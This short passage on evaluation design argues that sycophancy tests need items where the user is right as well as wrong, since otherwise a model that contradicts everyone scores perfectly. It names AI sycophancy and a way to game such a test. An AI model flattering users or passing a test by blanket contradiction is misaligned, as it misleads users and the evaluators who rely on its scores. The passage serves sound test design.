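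Sycophancy tests also need both questions in which the user is wrong and questions in which the user is right. If the user is always wrong, a model that contradicts everyone gets a perfect score.
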